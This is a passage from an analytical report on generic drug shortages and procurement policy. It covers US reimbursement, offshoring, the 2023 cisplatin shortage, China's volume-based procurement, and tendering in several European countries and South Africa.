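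*The Role of Government Reimbursement in Drug Shortages* (Yurukoglu, Liebman and Ridley, 2012) tested whether the cut led to shortages. Shortages rose most for drugs that earned a large share of their revenue from Medicare, as expected if the cut contributed to them. After the cut, a sterile injectable whose Medicare share was 10% lower had 0.66 fewer shortage days a year, against a mean of 60. A 10% cut in the payment to doctors was associated with 2.8 more shortage days a year.

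If that relationship is linear, halving the payment adds about 14 days, nearly a quarter of the mean. This effect is substantial but much smaller than the tenfold rise in shortages that the FDA recorded between the early 2000s and 2011, so other causes must have contributed. The surge came several years after the cut, perhaps because manufacturers let their plants deteriorate slowly, but the delay is also consistent with other explanations, such as tougher inspections.

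The drug company Amgen supplied the sales data and had funded one of the researchers, David Ridley. Medicare pays for Amgen's products, so the company would gain from evidence that payment cuts do harm. But the shortage records came from the University of Utah, and the researchers also got similar results with Medicare's own payment rates.

The result fits poorly with one prediction of the theory of misspecified objectives, that higher prices do little for reliability unless the award rule also changes. No buyer began or stopped scoring reliability in 2005, yet shortages responded to the change in payments. A likely reason is that a manufacturer loses its profit on every vial it can't deliver during an outage. It has five times as much to lose at $5 of profit a vial as at $1, so a backup line can pay for itself even though no buyer awards points for it. Wosińska gives this as the reason makers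 of expensive brand-name drugs keep spare capacity.

The new formula also limited what a reliable maker could charge. A clinic that pays 7% above the average price for a vial is reimbursed only 6% above it, so it loses money on every dose. The change therefore both lowered prices and penalized buyers who paid extra for a better supplier, and the study can't separate the effects of the two.

### Plants that moved to Asia

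About 15% of the plants making generics for the American market were abroad in the early 2000s, and over 80% were by 2020. In *Resilience of Global Supply Chains and Generic Drug Shortages*, Galdin (2024) asked whether the move abroad made shortages more common. She matched confidential FDA records of plant locations with customs records to trace injectable products sold between 2002 and 2019 to the plants that made them.

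Her main result is that drugs whose production moved to Asia are 56% more likely to face shortages than American-made ones, and that their shortages last 130 days longer on average. The draft's introduction gives 54% instead of 56%, and a second method gives a far smaller number.

That second method pairs each drug that moved with a similar drug that stayed, and compares their shortages before and after the move. Shortages became 13% more likely for the drugs that moved. But manufacturers may move drugs that are already likely to run short, for example because their prices are collapsing, and matching can't fully correct for this.

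To get around the problem, Galdin looked for something that pushes production toward Asia without otherwise affecting American shortages, and chose predicted changes in disease. When more people in a country are prone to an illness, the local market for drugs against it grows, and manufacturers tend to produce near large markets. The figures of 54% and 130 days come from comparing drugs by this predicted shift in production rather than by where manufacturers actually chose to produce.

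Part of the wide gap between 13% and 54% may arise because the larger figure describes drugs whose production moved entirely. The method also misattributes some shortages if growing Asian demand leads manufacturers to send scarce vials to Asian hospitals first, because it counts the resulting American shortage as an effect of the plant's location. Both methods indicate that moving production made shortages more likely, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

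In USP's figures for 2025, plants in the United States made 47% of the country's injectables by volume but 57% of the volume in shortage. India's shares were 16% and 26%, and the EU's were 20% and 5%. India did worst relative to its output, as Galdin's results would suggest, but American plants also did worse than average. Six of the drugs in shortage were intravenous fluids or diluents, which hospitals use in huge quantities, so a few American products could account for much of the American result. The EU's low share of shortages shows that foreign production need not be fragile.

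### What buyers reward in Galdin's model

Galdin then modeled the market to explain why manufacturers accept the risk. Buyers award market shares for a year by competitive bidding, before anyone knows which plants will fail. Each manufacturer first picks a location, where lower costs may come with a higher risk of disruption. It then decides how much to produce beyond its contracts as a reserve.

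When Galdin fitted the model to the data, buyers reacted strongly to price, but the weight they gave to a supplier's history of shortages was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. She thinks the more likely reason is that buyers can't easily trace that history, and notes that Vizient began paying for shortage records in 2021. She also found that American plants held smaller reserves than Asian ones, because stock costs them more, but that the output of Asian plants fell further when something went wrong.

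She also used the model to simulate three policies:

| Simulated policy | Consumer welfare | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced penalties for failing to deliver | 30–37% higher | Patients' access to drugs rises by 30–48% |
| Prices that rise with scarcity | 2–9% higher | Patients' access to drugs rises by 2–5% |
| Tax break of about 10% for production in the US | 1–2% higher | Drug prices rise by about 30% |

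The tax break makes shortages 7% less likely but increases expected unmet demand by 10%, since American plants hold smaller reserves. Penalties do far better because they make the unreliable supplier's low bid less profitable. All three policies raise prices and leave the market more concentrated.

These are simulations, and the ranking depends on manufacturers paying the penalties rather than giving up on cheap generic contracts.

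### Buyers who notice recalls but not inspections

In her University of Pennsylvania dissertation, *In Defense of the Middleman*, Ishitani (2025) found that some buyers do pay for reliability. She used freedom-of-information requests to obtain every FDA inspection result and recall from 2000 to 2022. About 57% of plants failed an inspection in that period, or 28% counting only the most serious grade. The FDA announced recalls of 12% of the drugs.

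Ishitani compared how purchases of a drug changed after each announcement with how purchases changed for drugs that had no announcement at the time. A failed inspection made little difference to purchases, even at the most serious grade. After a recall, purchases of the drug fell by 60%, and the effect lasted up to ten years.

A maker may have nothing to sell just after a recall, which could explain an early drop without any decision by buyers, but wouldn't easily explain one that lasts for years after the maker has solved the problem. Ishitani also estimated from about 68,000 auctions that buyers would pay 2% more for each 10% reduction in the probability of a recall. If the same rate holds for larger reductions, a maker with half its rival's recall risk could charge about 10% more and still compete.

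The buyers in Galdin's study would pay almost nothing for reliability. But Ishitani studies different buyers, the purchasing groups of wholesalers and pharmacy chains, some of which score suppliers' delivery records under written rules. A pharmacy loses the sale when a drug is out of stock, while a hospital still gets its fixed payment for the patient's stay. The studies also measure reliability differently. A recall is public and tied to a named product, whereas a hospital would have to piece together a shortage history.

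Purchases hardly responded to inspection results even though the results are available, which suggests that publishing more information may not be enough. One possible reason is that failures are so common that they barely distinguish one maker from another. Another is that buyers often don't know which plant made a product. Ishitani's own interpretation is that buyers care about quality mainly when it threatens their supply.

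Punishing a manufacturer can also make shortages more likely. In markets with few manufacturers, a recall raised the probability of a national shortage by 41%, because competitors couldn't make up for the lost sales.

### The cisplatin shortage of 2023

Cisplatin is an old platinum-based chemotherapy drug that can cure testicular cancer and is a standard treatment for several others. By 2022, about half of the American supply came from one plant that the company Intas owns near Ahmedabad, India.

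FDA inspectors visited the Intas plant in late November 2022 and found bags of shredded and torn quality records. They also learned that an employee had poured acid on some of the documents. Intas suspended production to deal with the problems, though the FDA hadn't ordered it to.

Hospitals and wholesalers used up their stocks over the winter, and in February 2023 the FDA declared a shortage. The other makers couldn't double their output at short notice. Doctors switched patients to carboplatin, a related drug that Intas also supplied, and by spring carboplatin was short as well.

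That June, the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of leading American cancer centres, published a survey in which 70% of responding centres were short of cisplatin and 93% were short of carboplatin. These were the centres best placed to cope. Wosińska recounts from press reports that large hospital systems had used their purchasing power and inventory software to stock up early. Suppliers then rationed what was left according to past orders, which favoured the same large customers. Many small independent clinics, often in rural areas, had to ration treatment, delay it or send patients to distant centres.

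The FDA temporarily let Qilu, a Chinese manufacturer with no American licence for cisplatin, ship the drug to the United States. The shortage officially ended in June 2024, about sixteen months after it began.

The case fits the account of cheap, concentrated supply whose reliability buyers cannot see, but it doesn't prove that low prices caused the failure. Other makers sold cisplatin into the same market without destroying their records. A scored award might not have helped, because buyers would have needed to know that the plant's records were unreliable before the inspectors did. A rule limiting any one plant to a third of the supply would have made the gap smaller without requiring that knowledge, though it would not have prevented the gap.

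### Attempts to pay for reliability

Wosińska and Janet Woodcock, then head of the FDA's drug centre, proposed in 2012 that buyers be given measures of manufacturing quality. The FDA has since developed a rating called Quality Management Maturity, which assesses how far a plant's practices go beyond the legal minimum. USP and an industry group, the Healthcare Industry Resilience Collaborative, have their own schemes. All three were still in early or pilot phases in March 2026, according to Wosińska's Brookings testimony. She expects them to achieve little unless hospitals have a financial incentive to use them, and Ishitani's finding on inspections supports that view.

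Medicare now pays small independent hospitals to keep a reserve of essential medicines. It covers only its own share of the cost, although the reserve has to serve all patients. In a hypothetical hospital where the reserve costs $50,000 a year and Medicare patients account for 40% of business, Medicare pays $20,000. The hospital has to pay the other $30,000 and provide staff to track the stock and report on it. Wosińska says these terms limit participation and recommends a fixed payment that covers the full cost of the reserve.

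The federal government is also building a six-month reserve of active ingredients, but for only about 26 drugs, while the FDA's original list of essential medicines had more than 220. An ingredient reserve would protect hospitals if Indian or Chinese ingredient plants stopped exporting. It would have done little to ease the cisplatin shortage, because the missing capacity was in the plants that fill the vials.

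Civica, a nonprofit company that American hospital systems founded in 2018, vets manufacturers and signs long-term supply agreements with them on behalf of its member hospitals. Because the agreements commit to volumes, a manufacturer knows its sales for several years and can plan its ingredients and production, which a quality rating alone would not allow. Without such commitments, a generic production line may switch among 20 to 30 products a year, and each changeover takes time and risks contamination. Wosińska presents Civica as a workable model but does not estimate its effect on shortages. That effect would be hard to measure because Civica chooses both its medicines and its manufacturers, and might have had fewer failures under any contract.

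Wosińska and Frank (2023), in *Federal Policies to Address Persistent Generic Drug Shortages*, proposed paying hospitals that take steps to prevent shortages, combined with support for plant upgrades and a government-funded reserve. In May 2024 the Senate Finance Committee drafted a similar programme for generic sterile injectables. Medicare would pay hospitals and doctors extra if they signed contracts of at least three years with more reliable makers, committed to a meaningful volume and arranged a backup supplier. The draft would also end the Medicaid rule that requires makers to pay back price increases.

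Hospitals worry that ending the rule would reduce their 340B discounts. Wosińska replies that shortage-prone generics account for very little of those discounts. Ishitani finds in simulations that subsidies for high-quality generics would help at first but would probably leave fewer manufacturers in the long run.

The committee's plan also needs a way to tell which makers are reliable. Wosińska suggests paying a bonus if the contracted drug arrives as specified, so that nobody has to rate the plant. Delivery is easy to check, but it is a weak signal of reliability because serious failures are so rare that most unreliable makers would earn the bonus too. In March 2026 the programme was still a proposal.

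Another old cancer drug, ifosfamide, which doctors use against testicular cancer and sarcoma, had also run short after quality problems at a key supplier. In September 2026, 94% of cancer centres in a new NCCN survey were short of it, and some still had too little cisplatin and carboplatin (Caffrey, 2026). To keep patients on their intended doses, 61% of the centres had to take measures such as reducing waste and adjusting treatment schedules. Cancer drug shortages had worsened again by October, and ASHP blamed disruptions at Pfizer and rising demand (Jeffries, 2026, *Cancer drug shortages worsen*).

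## China: national bidding with guaranteed volume

American makers of hospital generics win contracts without knowing how much they will sell, and Wosińska thinks that firm commitments to buy would make their supply more reliable. China has made such commitments since 2019, first in eleven cities and later nationwide. Under its volume-based procurement programme, the state adds up how much of an off-patent medicine public hospitals need, promises most of that volume to the winning bidders and limits in advance how many can win. The programme had covered 555 medicines after twelve rounds of bidding, according to 许's report on the latest round, *第十二批集采发生哪些变化* (2026). Researchers have measured the programme's effect on prices well but have hardly measured its effect on supply.

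### From a fixed price to a fixed volume

China's earlier provincial tenders fixed a price but no quantity. Winners then had to bargain again with each hospital and might sell very little, which *The impact of China’s National Drug Centralized Procurement Policy* calls "winning the bid but losing the market". Some winners did not deliver if their price proved too low to cover their costs, especially for the cheapest generics, according to *Effects of Volume-Price Contracts on Pharmaceutical Prices*. *The impact of drug shortages on drug prices* notes that the national monitoring platform reported shortages of 1,947 drugs in the first five months of 2018, before the new programme began.

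The pilot opened for bids in late 2018 and covered 31 medicines. Cao, Yi and Yu (2022), in *Competitive Bidding in Drug Procurement*, describe its rules. A generic could enter only if tests had shown it to be equivalent to the original brand. Each firm submitted a sealed bid at least 10% below its previous price. The lowest bid won, and officials could then try to negotiate it down further. They reached agreements for 25 of the 31 medicines.

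The winner had to sell at the agreed price for a year and in return got 60–70% of the volume that public hospitals had bought the year before. Every hospital had a quota, and managers who missed it risked funding cuts or demotion. The pilot was therefore close to a single-winner tender, but losing bidders could still compete for the remaining 30–40%.

The size of the guaranteed share affects both the price and the losers' chances of survival. Cao and colleagues modelled a brand and a generic that work equally well, although patients prefer the brand. If the guaranteed share is small, the brand maker would rather charge its loyal customers a high price than compete for the contract, so the generic maker can win with a high bid. As the share grows, the brand maker would lose more sales by losing the contract, and both firms bid lower. A guarantee covering the whole market would push the price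 down to cost and leave the loser with no sales. Cao and colleagues suggest that a government might guarantee less than the whole market to keep firms from leaving.

### What the price study counts

The three Stanford economists compared nine provinces that contained pilot cities with fifteen that did not, using quarterly sales data for the 25 medicines. They used a difference-in-differences method, attributing to the programme the change in the first group beyond the change in the second. By this measure, average prices fell by 47.4%. Winners, which were generic makers for 22 of the 25 medicines, cut their prices by 59.4% on average. The comparison is fairly convincing because prices in the two groups had followed similar trends before the pilot.

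Cao and colleagues also estimated the programme's effect on welfare for blood-pressure medicines. They counted patients' gains from lower prices, patients' losses when hospitals steer them away from a preferred brand, and changes in companies' profits and public insurance spending. Insurance spending fell by 24.3%. Patients were 39.2% better off if their preference for brands had no medical basis, but 9.8% worse off if that preference should count towards their welfare.

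The calculation leaves out reliability of supply by assuming that every product is always available at its price, so shortages cannot reduce anyone's welfare. Cao and colleagues argue that competitive bidding leads to a price at which the winner still makes a profit, which keeps the medicine available. That is plausible for a firm that knows its costs and can wait for a better contract, but not all later winners were such firms.

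### Which sellers left

Cao and colleagues found that the number of firms selling each medicine in a pilot province fell by only about 0.3 on average in the year after the pilot began. They had no later data and warned that losing firms might leave gradually.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of Chinese volume-based procurement on pharmaceutical market concentration*, compared the pilot cities with similar regions, using a government database of hospital purchases. The winners' share of volume rose from 21.5% to 75.2%. In the paper's main table, the total number of companies selling the 25 medicines fell from 193 to 171 in the pilot cities and rose from 184 to 185 in the other regions. The abstract instead reports falls of 18 and 6, respectively.

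The same table shows that the losses were very uneven. The blood-pressure drug amlodipine went from 58 sellers to 40, and a diarrhoea medicine from 23 to 17. Of the other 23 medicines, four lost one or two sellers each, five gained sellers and 14 kept the same number. Most departures were therefore from crowded markets, where losing a seller matters least. Yang and colleagues welcome the concentration because China's drug industry was highly fragmented and the companies leaving were mainly those without an equivalence certificate. But their data end in November 2019, nine months after the contracts began, and a firm can keep its licence and sell off old stock for longer than that.

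### Few tendered medicines on the shortage lists

The best evidence in the programme's favour comes from *Drug shortages in China* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2023), which uses the official shortage lists that 24 provinces published between 2018 and 2021. Of the 218 drugs that the programme bought in its first five rounds, only 14, or about 6%, were among the 408 drugs on these lists. By comparison, 72% of the drugs on a national emergency list had run short. Song and colleagues suggest that volume-based procurement may help to relieve shortages.

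The comparison is too weak to support this. China's official definition of a shortage covers only drugs that are hard to replace. The programme buys medicines with several interchangeable versions, so most of them were unlikely to qualify for the shortage lists even if one supplier failed. Many had also been in the programme for only part of the period, and the fifth round took place in mid-2021. The drugs most often on the lists were old injectables such as methotrexate and protamine, some of which have only one or two approved makers. The study does show that most of China's officially recognized shortages arose outside the programme.

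### Winners that failed to deliver

By late November 2026, the authorities had punished seven companies for failing to supply medicines under the national programme, two over failures in 2021 and five in 2026. *风暴眼丨中标集采药却接连断供，7家药企被处罚，是谁的问题？* (洄野, 2026), an investigation for the news site Phoenix, traced several of the cases. Such punishments are rare. *495家企业投标第12批国家组织药品集采* (彭 and 龚, 2026) reports that more than 800 companies had won contracts in the first eleven rounds. The increase in 2026 may partly reflect stricter enforcement.

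Low prices were clearly involved in some of the failures. Beijing Baiao won a contract in 2019 for the hepatitis drug entecavir at 0.2 yuan a tablet, often delivered too little, and stopped production in May and June 2021 without warning buyers. It blamed the pandemic and the cost of ingredients. The insulin maker Tianmai bid the lowest price, or within 0.03 yuan of it, for its three products, according to 虎嗅网's *华润投资的创新药企，上了集采“黑名单”* (2026). It lost 115 million yuan in 2023, and in September 2026 the Joint Procurement Office, which runs the bidding, cancelled its awards. But Tianmai had also spent heavily on an insulin pill that regulators refused to approve. Two larger Chinese insulin makers had gross margins of about 77% in 2024, although one still made a loss that year, mainly because of the programme's price cuts.

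Other failures had little to do with unusually low bids. In November 2023, Fukangren, a research company, won a contract for dopamine, an injection that hospitals use to treat shock. Its price was not low for the product. The company had received its licence less than 20 days earlier, relied on another company's plant, and had been paying staff late since 2022. Buyers check a bidder's production licences and capacity much more than its finances, so they awarded the contract anyway. Fukangren supplied the drug for two years before it ran out of money.

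The Indian company Hetero had trouble supplying the diabetes drug dapagliflozin after only a month because it could not schedule enough production in India, according to an industry expert whom 洄野 interviewed. Another Indian company, Eugia, lost its award for the cancer drug letrozole in October 2026. In each case, the buyer needed to know whether the firm could keep producing, and could learn little about that from the bid price.

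The penalty is exclusion from national bidding. *两个药品被取消国家药品集采中选资格 相关企业被列入违规名单* (每日经济新闻, 2026) reports that Eugia was excluded for four years and Farmak, a foreign maker of a contrast agent for scans, for two. Exclusion should worry a firm with many products, but it means little to one that is already insolvent. It may also remove a useful supplier from later rounds.

### Medicines that never reach the hospital

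Many delivery problems never lead to a penalty. In August 2025, Guangzhou's procurement platform listed 675 winning medicines from 270 companies with low delivery rates. For 419 products, the rate was zero. The published account does not give the number of products monitored or the size of the missing orders, so the figures do not show how much medicine hospitals went without.

Low prices also reduce what distributors earn, because their fee is a percentage of the value of the goods. A sales representative told 洄野 that the fee is 5–8% and that a truckload of amlodipine once worth millions of yuan may now be worth only tens of thousands. On a load worth 50,000 yuan, the distributor earns 2,500–4,000 yuan and must pay for fuel and a driver from that. Small orders from remote counties can therefore lose money. A distributor that delays them usually risks only a warning or a lower credit score.

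The effects may be minor at large hospitals. A pharmacist at one told 洄野 that five or six tendered products had run out there in 2026, but that similar products were usually available. Patients elsewhere had more trouble. The representative's relative, who has a rare liver disease, could find no tendered version of ursodeoxycholic acid in the hospital or pharmacies of a small county town. Patients who take eltrombopag to raise their blood platelets said their usual generic was almost impossible to find for four months after it joined the programme in February 2026. They were reluctant to switch because they could not predict how they would respond to another version. Higher demand could have caused some of the shortage, because the programme had made the drug far cheaper, at 120 yuan a box compared with 3,500 for the original brand.

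### The quality dispute

The tenth round, at the end of 2024, cut prices by a record average of more than 70%. According to policycn's *reforming national drug procurement*, it intensified a debate over whether very cheap medicines were safe and effective, whether doctors and patients had enough choice, and whether companies were bidding below cost. policycn's *NHSA 'anti-involution' in drug procurement* reports that in early 2025 the government mentioned drug procurement in its annual work report for the first time and called for stricter supervision of quality. The drug regulator said it would keep inspecting every winning manufacturer and testing samples of every winning product, according to China Daily's *55 drugs included in latest round of natl centralized drug procurement*.

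By mid-2026, more than ten companies had lost awards because these inspections found problems on their production lines, according to 财新网's *多家集采中选企业因质量风险被取消资格 上市后如何加强监管？* (2026). This count covers only winners, so it can't show whether cheap winners have more faults than other manufacturers. Passing a sample test shows that a tablet meets its specification, but critics also doubt how well patients do on it. Settling that question would take clinical comparisons of the cheapest winning drugs with other versions.

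Enforcing quality can also interrupt supply. In June 2026 inspectors found serious defects on Huatai's production line for amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug, and the company had to stop the line. Huatai held the contract for seven regions, according to 澎湃新闻's *集采药产线存严重缺陷，药企被罚，患者能否追偿？* (2026). Three other companies also won amiodarone contracts in 2023, which made replacing Huatai easier than it would have been under the pilot's rules. Published accounts of the cancellations list which companies lost awards, but not how quickly replacements arrived.

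### Making the lowest bid count for less

The insurance administration, which oversees the programme, has since tried to reduce the advantage of very low bids. Here are the main changes:

| | Pilot, 2018 | Eleventh round, 2025 | Twelfth round, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry tests | Equivalence to the original | Also at least two years' experience | Also proof of a Chinese inspection for foreign-made generics |
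| Winning products per medicine | 1 | About 8 | About 8 |
| Hospitals' requests | By medicine | By medicine or by brand | By brand |
| Area supplied | Pilot cities | Provinces, each with a primary supplier | Whole country |
| Effect of a very low bid | Wins the contract | May no longer set the price ceiling | May win without guaranteed volume |

A fixed number of places on the shortlist still limits how many firms can win. A bid must also normally be no more than 1.8 times an anchor price. When the anchor was the lowest bid, one extremely low bid could eliminate most of its rivals. The eleventh round's draft rules instead set the anchor at half the average shortlisted price when that was higher than the lowest bid, according to *China’s 11th National Drug VBP Draft Unveils Major Pricing & Competition Reforms*. In the twelfth round, the anchor was either the average minus one standard deviation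 (a measure of the bids' spread) or the lowest bid, whichever was higher. A bid more than two standard deviations below the average could still win, but it got no guaranteed volume and did not take another firm's place.

Suppose eight shortlisted firms bid 0.08, 0.42, 0.44, 0.50, 0.51, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.75 yuan a tablet. If the anchor is the lowest bid, the ceiling is 0.144 yuan and only the cheapest firm wins. If the anchor is half the average bid, the ceiling is 0.45 yuan and three firms win. The twelfth round's formula raises the ceiling to about 0.55 yuan, so five firms win, but the cheapest gets no guaranteed volume.

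The formula penalizes bids that are low compared with the others, whatever the product costs to make. If every firm bids below cost, the average is low too and no bid stands out. If the average includes the low bid itself, the formula also cannot penalize any bid when there are fewer than six, because none can be more than two standard deviations below the average. That should seldom matter in the twelfth round, which attracted about 15 firms per medicine.

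The switch to brands may do more for reliability. Hospitals know from experience which suppliers deliver, and they can now request those suppliers' products. An unknown firm with a low bid is unlikely to attract large requests, according to Jiang Changsong, a researcher at a national health insurance institute, in an interview reported by 许. Delivery performance therefore affects how much a firm sells, even though the bidding awards no points for it. But brand requests also give companies a reason to market to hospitals again. Before the pilot, sales commissions typically made up 20–30% of drug prices, according to Cao and colleagues.

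The new rules encourage small rural clinics to submit joint requests and let them choose among winning brands, according to 北京日报's *新一批国家药品集采开标* (2026). Larger orders should make delivery more worthwhile for distributors, though their fee still depends on the price of the goods.

The results of the twelfth round came out on 31 July 2026. 327 companies won with 521 products, covering all 65 medicines on tender. Ten original brands won, compared with none in the tenth round. Patients were due to start receiving the medicines by the end of 2026, so it is too early to judge deliveries.

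The eleventh-round contracts began in February 2026, and some failed quickly. The round included dapagliflozin, which Hetero struggled to supply, and a maker of pain-relief patches lost its award in April over production defects. These cases involve very few of the round's 453 winning products, but they show that stricter entry tests did not keep out every unreliable firm. The authorities also kept winning prices secret for the first time, to ease price wars, according to Caixin's *China Eases Drug Procurement Rules, Keeps Winning Bids Secret* (2025). That makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the cheapest winners fail more often.

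### Whether guaranteed volume protects supply

Guaranteed volume lets a manufacturer plan ahead, as Civica's agreements do in the United States. The pilot's one-year contracts were too short to justify much investment, but the eleventh round's draft rules set contracts of about three years.

The guarantee doesn't protect the maker if its costs rise. Suppose a company must deliver 100 million tablets a year at 0.20 yuan each. If a tablet costs 0.17 yuan to make, the company earns 3 million yuan a year. If more expensive ingredients then add 0.05 yuan per tablet, it loses 2 million yuan a year, and a larger guaranteed volume would increase the loss. Fu Shuyong, a professor at Shenyang Pharmaceutical University, told 洄野 that makers without their own ingredient plants can then stop the losses by breaking the contract. Even if the drug is profitable, a company may use the production line for another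 product that earns more.

Winning also seems to have reduced companies' profits. *Can the Profitability of Medical Enterprises Be Improved*, a study of 65 listed Chinese generic makers from 2011 to 2020, found that winners' net profits fell significantly after the policy began and that the effect grew over time. This is evidence against the idea that guaranteed sales pay for spare capacity. However, the study did not measure investment or reliability, and some of the lost profit had come from very high prices.

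The opposite risk, that the programme shuts out losing firms and leaves hospitals dependent on a few winners, was greater in the pilot than it is now. Each medicine now has about eight winning products, so hospitals should rarely be left without an alternative if one fails. Losing firms can also sell to hospitals. In Shanghai, hospitals may buy a losing product as long as they buy no more of it than of the winners, according to a notice from the city's insurance bureau (上海市医疗保障局, *关于本市做好第十一批国家组织药品集中采购和使用有关工作的通知*, 2026).

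Even when a tender has eight winners, they may all buy their active ingredient from the same one or two plants. *A pharmaceutical policy accident*, a study of an antibiotic shortage, argues that Chinese tenders with quality criteria for ingredients, along with stricter environmental rules, encouraged ingredient makers to consolidate. If so, even a tender that scores quality can make the ingredient supply more fragile, including for buyers in other countries.

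The evidence supports having several winners more than it supports guaranteeing their volume. A guarantee probably helps a sound company to plan, but it did not keep weak companies supplying, and nobody seems to have measured whether winners deliver more reliably than they did before. Researchers could measure this in China with the database that Yang and colleagues used, which records hospitals' orders and deliveries and covers an estimated 80% or more of the drugs that medical institutions buy. Because medicines joined the programme in different years, researchers could compare how much of each order arrived before and after a medicine joined, using medicines that had not yet joined as a control group.

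## Denmark, Sweden, Belgium, Hungary and South Africa: price competition with different results

A company that wins a national contract in China now keeps it for about three years, while a winner in Denmark keeps it for two weeks. If price competition alone weakened supply, every country that buys on price should have supply problems. The five countries in this section all made companies compete on price, but they differed in how long contracts lasted, how easily losing companies could return and whether prices could rise again.

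Shortages are too widespread for their presence alone to distinguish countries that tender from those that don't. PGEU (2026), the association of Europe's community pharmacists, found shortages in 26 of the 27 countries it surveyed for 2025. Respondents applied their own national definitions, so their answers aren't comparable enough to rank the countries.

### Denmark: a new winner every two weeks

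Every two weeks, companies tell the Danish Medicines Agency what they will charge pharmacies for the next two weeks. The state bases its reimbursement on the cheapest pack in each group of interchangeable products. Pharmacists must offer that pack, so its maker gets almost the whole market. If the maker can't deliver, the agency takes the pack off the list and the next-cheapest company supplies the market at its own bid price.

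Vogler, Gombocz and Zimmermann (2017), of Austria's public health institute, compared the Danish system with tendering in Belgium and the Netherlands in *Tendering for off-patent outpatient medicines*. Danish public spending on medicines fell by more than 20% from 2007 to 2015, while consumption rose by more than 25%. The researchers found no sign of limited availability in Denmark. Everyone they interviewed there liked the system, including generic manufacturers, although generic manufacturers in the Netherlands opposed the Dutch system.

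That is weak evidence of reliable supply. The Danish interviews, from early 2016, covered five organisations, none of which represented patients. The study also gives no count of Danish shortages. Vogler and colleagues concluded that they had no strong evidence for or against tendering as a cause of shortages.

### How often the cheapest Danish pack is missing

Later figures show that Danish winners often fail to deliver. In 2019, it was not unusual for more than 250 of the cheapest packs to be out of stock on the first day of a two-week period, according to Danmarks Apotekerforening (2019), the pharmacy association. According to the association's *Lægemidler i Danmark 2024-25*, 74% of the packs that pharmacies dispensed in 2024 were the original winners, and another 8% were the cheapest packs left after a winner had failed to deliver. So about one in ten of the packs dispensed as the cheapest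 available was a substitute for the original winner.

The price-only rule does pick unreliable winners, but most failures do not leave patients without the medicine because other makers usually still have stock. Charts in Lægemiddelstyrelsen's *16. Møde i Det Nationale Råd for Forsyningssikkerhed af Lægemidler* (2026) show that the average number of packs that neither wholesaler could deliver has been between 400 and 850 since 2018. The number of packs and groups with no immediate replacement has been 35 or fewer since late 2019.

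Supply has nevertheless become less reliable. In 2015, between 6 and 10 whole groups of medicines were missing, depending on how broadly you define a group. By 2019 the range was 25 to 45, according to Danmarks Apotekerforening (2019). The agency handled 123 supply problems in the first quarter of 2021 and 300 in the first quarter of 2026, even though companies stopped having to report problems with every medicine in May 2023. The bidding rules stayed much the same, so they don't easily explain the timing, unless the damage took many years to build up.

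Patients notice more supply problems than the replacement figures suggest. In an October 2025 poll for the pharmacy association, nearly half of regular medicine users said their pharmacy had lacked their medicine in the past year because of suppliers' problems. Danmarks Apotekerforening (2020) linked delivery failures to only about two in 100 pharmacy visits. At that rate, someone who goes once a month has a 22% chance of at least one such visit a year. The rate would have to be about five in 100 for that chance to reach nearly half.

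Denmark no longer relies on competition alone. Since 1 July 2024, companies have had a legal duty to hold stocks of critical medicines, which they had until 1 January 2025 to build up (Sundhedsministeriet, 2024). Wholesalers have reported fewer delivery failures since that summer, but the Danish Medicines Agency said it could not establish why (Lægemiddelstyrelsen, *Referat af 15. møde i Nationalt råd for forsyningssikkerhed af lægemidler*, 2025).

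The stocks may not explain the fall. It began before companies were required to hold them, and the agency's data lack reports from one large company for at least part of the period. Hospital back orders stayed high. Lægemiddelstyrelsen's *14. Møde i Det Nationale Råd for Forsyningssikkerhed af Lægemidler* (2025) records applications to dispense special replacements for 131 missing medicines by late May 2025, compared with 149 in all of 2024. More than one in three companies covered by the rules have applied for exemptions, according to The Pharma Letter's *Industry questions Danish medicine stockpile mandate* (2026). The agency's evaluation of the law is due in December 2026.

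### Sweden: prices that can rise again

Sweden runs a similar contest every month. Bidders must show that they can supply the whole market for the month, and the state agency in charge names two reserve products alongside each winner. *Pricing and reimbursement of off-patent medicines dispensed in community pharmacies* (Epstein, 2025), which received no outside funding, compares this system with Spain's.

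Swedish prices fall by an average of 90% after two years when there are five or more competitors, but by only about 20% when there are no more than two. A company can raise its price again the next month, up to a ceiling. Once generics have competed for six months and prices have fallen by at least 70%, the ceiling is 35% of the price before competition. A pack that has dropped from 1,000 kronor to 100 can therefore go back up to 350.

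In Spain, if one company lowers its official price, all its rivals must match it within three months, and raising a price again requires a laborious request. Companies therefore leave official prices alone and compete by giving pharmacies discounts, typically estimated at 30–40%. Spanish prices for off-patent medicines are 51% to 109% higher than Swedish ones, depending on the method of comparison.

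Epstein argues that the freedom to raise prices makes stock-outs less likely, because a company whose ingredients become more expensive can charge more instead of selling at a loss or leaving the market. That is plausible, but the comparison includes no shortage counts for either country, so it is better evidence that Swedish competition cuts prices than that it keeps supply reliable.

### Belgium: a winner without the capacity

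Belgium tendered two medicines in 2007 and 2008, the cholesterol drug simvastatin and the blood-pressure drug amlodipine, and then abandoned tendering. The public insurer reimbursed the winning product at 75%, or 85% for groups such as pensioners, and competing products at 50%. Losing companies could therefore stay on the market, although their products cost patients more.

The amlodipine tender collapsed because the winning company lacked the capacity to supply. The insurer told Vogler and colleagues that it had checked bidders' ability to deliver, but it had set no penalty for failure and had not arranged for another bidder to step in. Generic makers had also filed court cases, and opposition was fierce.

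This failure came too early for years of price pressure to have weakened the supplier. Better vetting of bidders might have prevented it, and a Danish-style ranking would have given the insurer a backup supplier.

The simvastatin tender did go through and saved €14.6 million. But the insurer's spending on cholesterol drugs that Belgium had not tendered, mainly atorvastatin and rosuvastatin, rose enough to cancel the saving.

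### Hungary: the last seller of pemetrexed

Hungary's experience with the cancer drug pemetrexed comes closest to what critics of single-winner tenders predict. The first tenders brought very low prices. All but one manufacturer then withdrew from the Hungarian market. The one that remained repeatedly had trouble keeping up supply, and years later it raised its price.

Here competitors left before the trouble began, as expected if tendering removes the firms that could have supplied the medicine when the winner could not. But this is only one medicine, and people remember it because it went wrong. The sequence also does not show why the price rose. The manufacturer may have exploited its monopoly, or the earlier price may never have covered its costs.

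### South Africa: fourteen years of tenders

In *The impact of pharmaceutical tendering on prices and market concentration*, Wouters, Sandberg and colleagues analysed all the medicine contracts they could find that the South African government awarded between 2003 and 2016, 8,701 in total. Two of the four authors worked for the national health department, which has an interest in the tenders looking successful, but the contracts are public.

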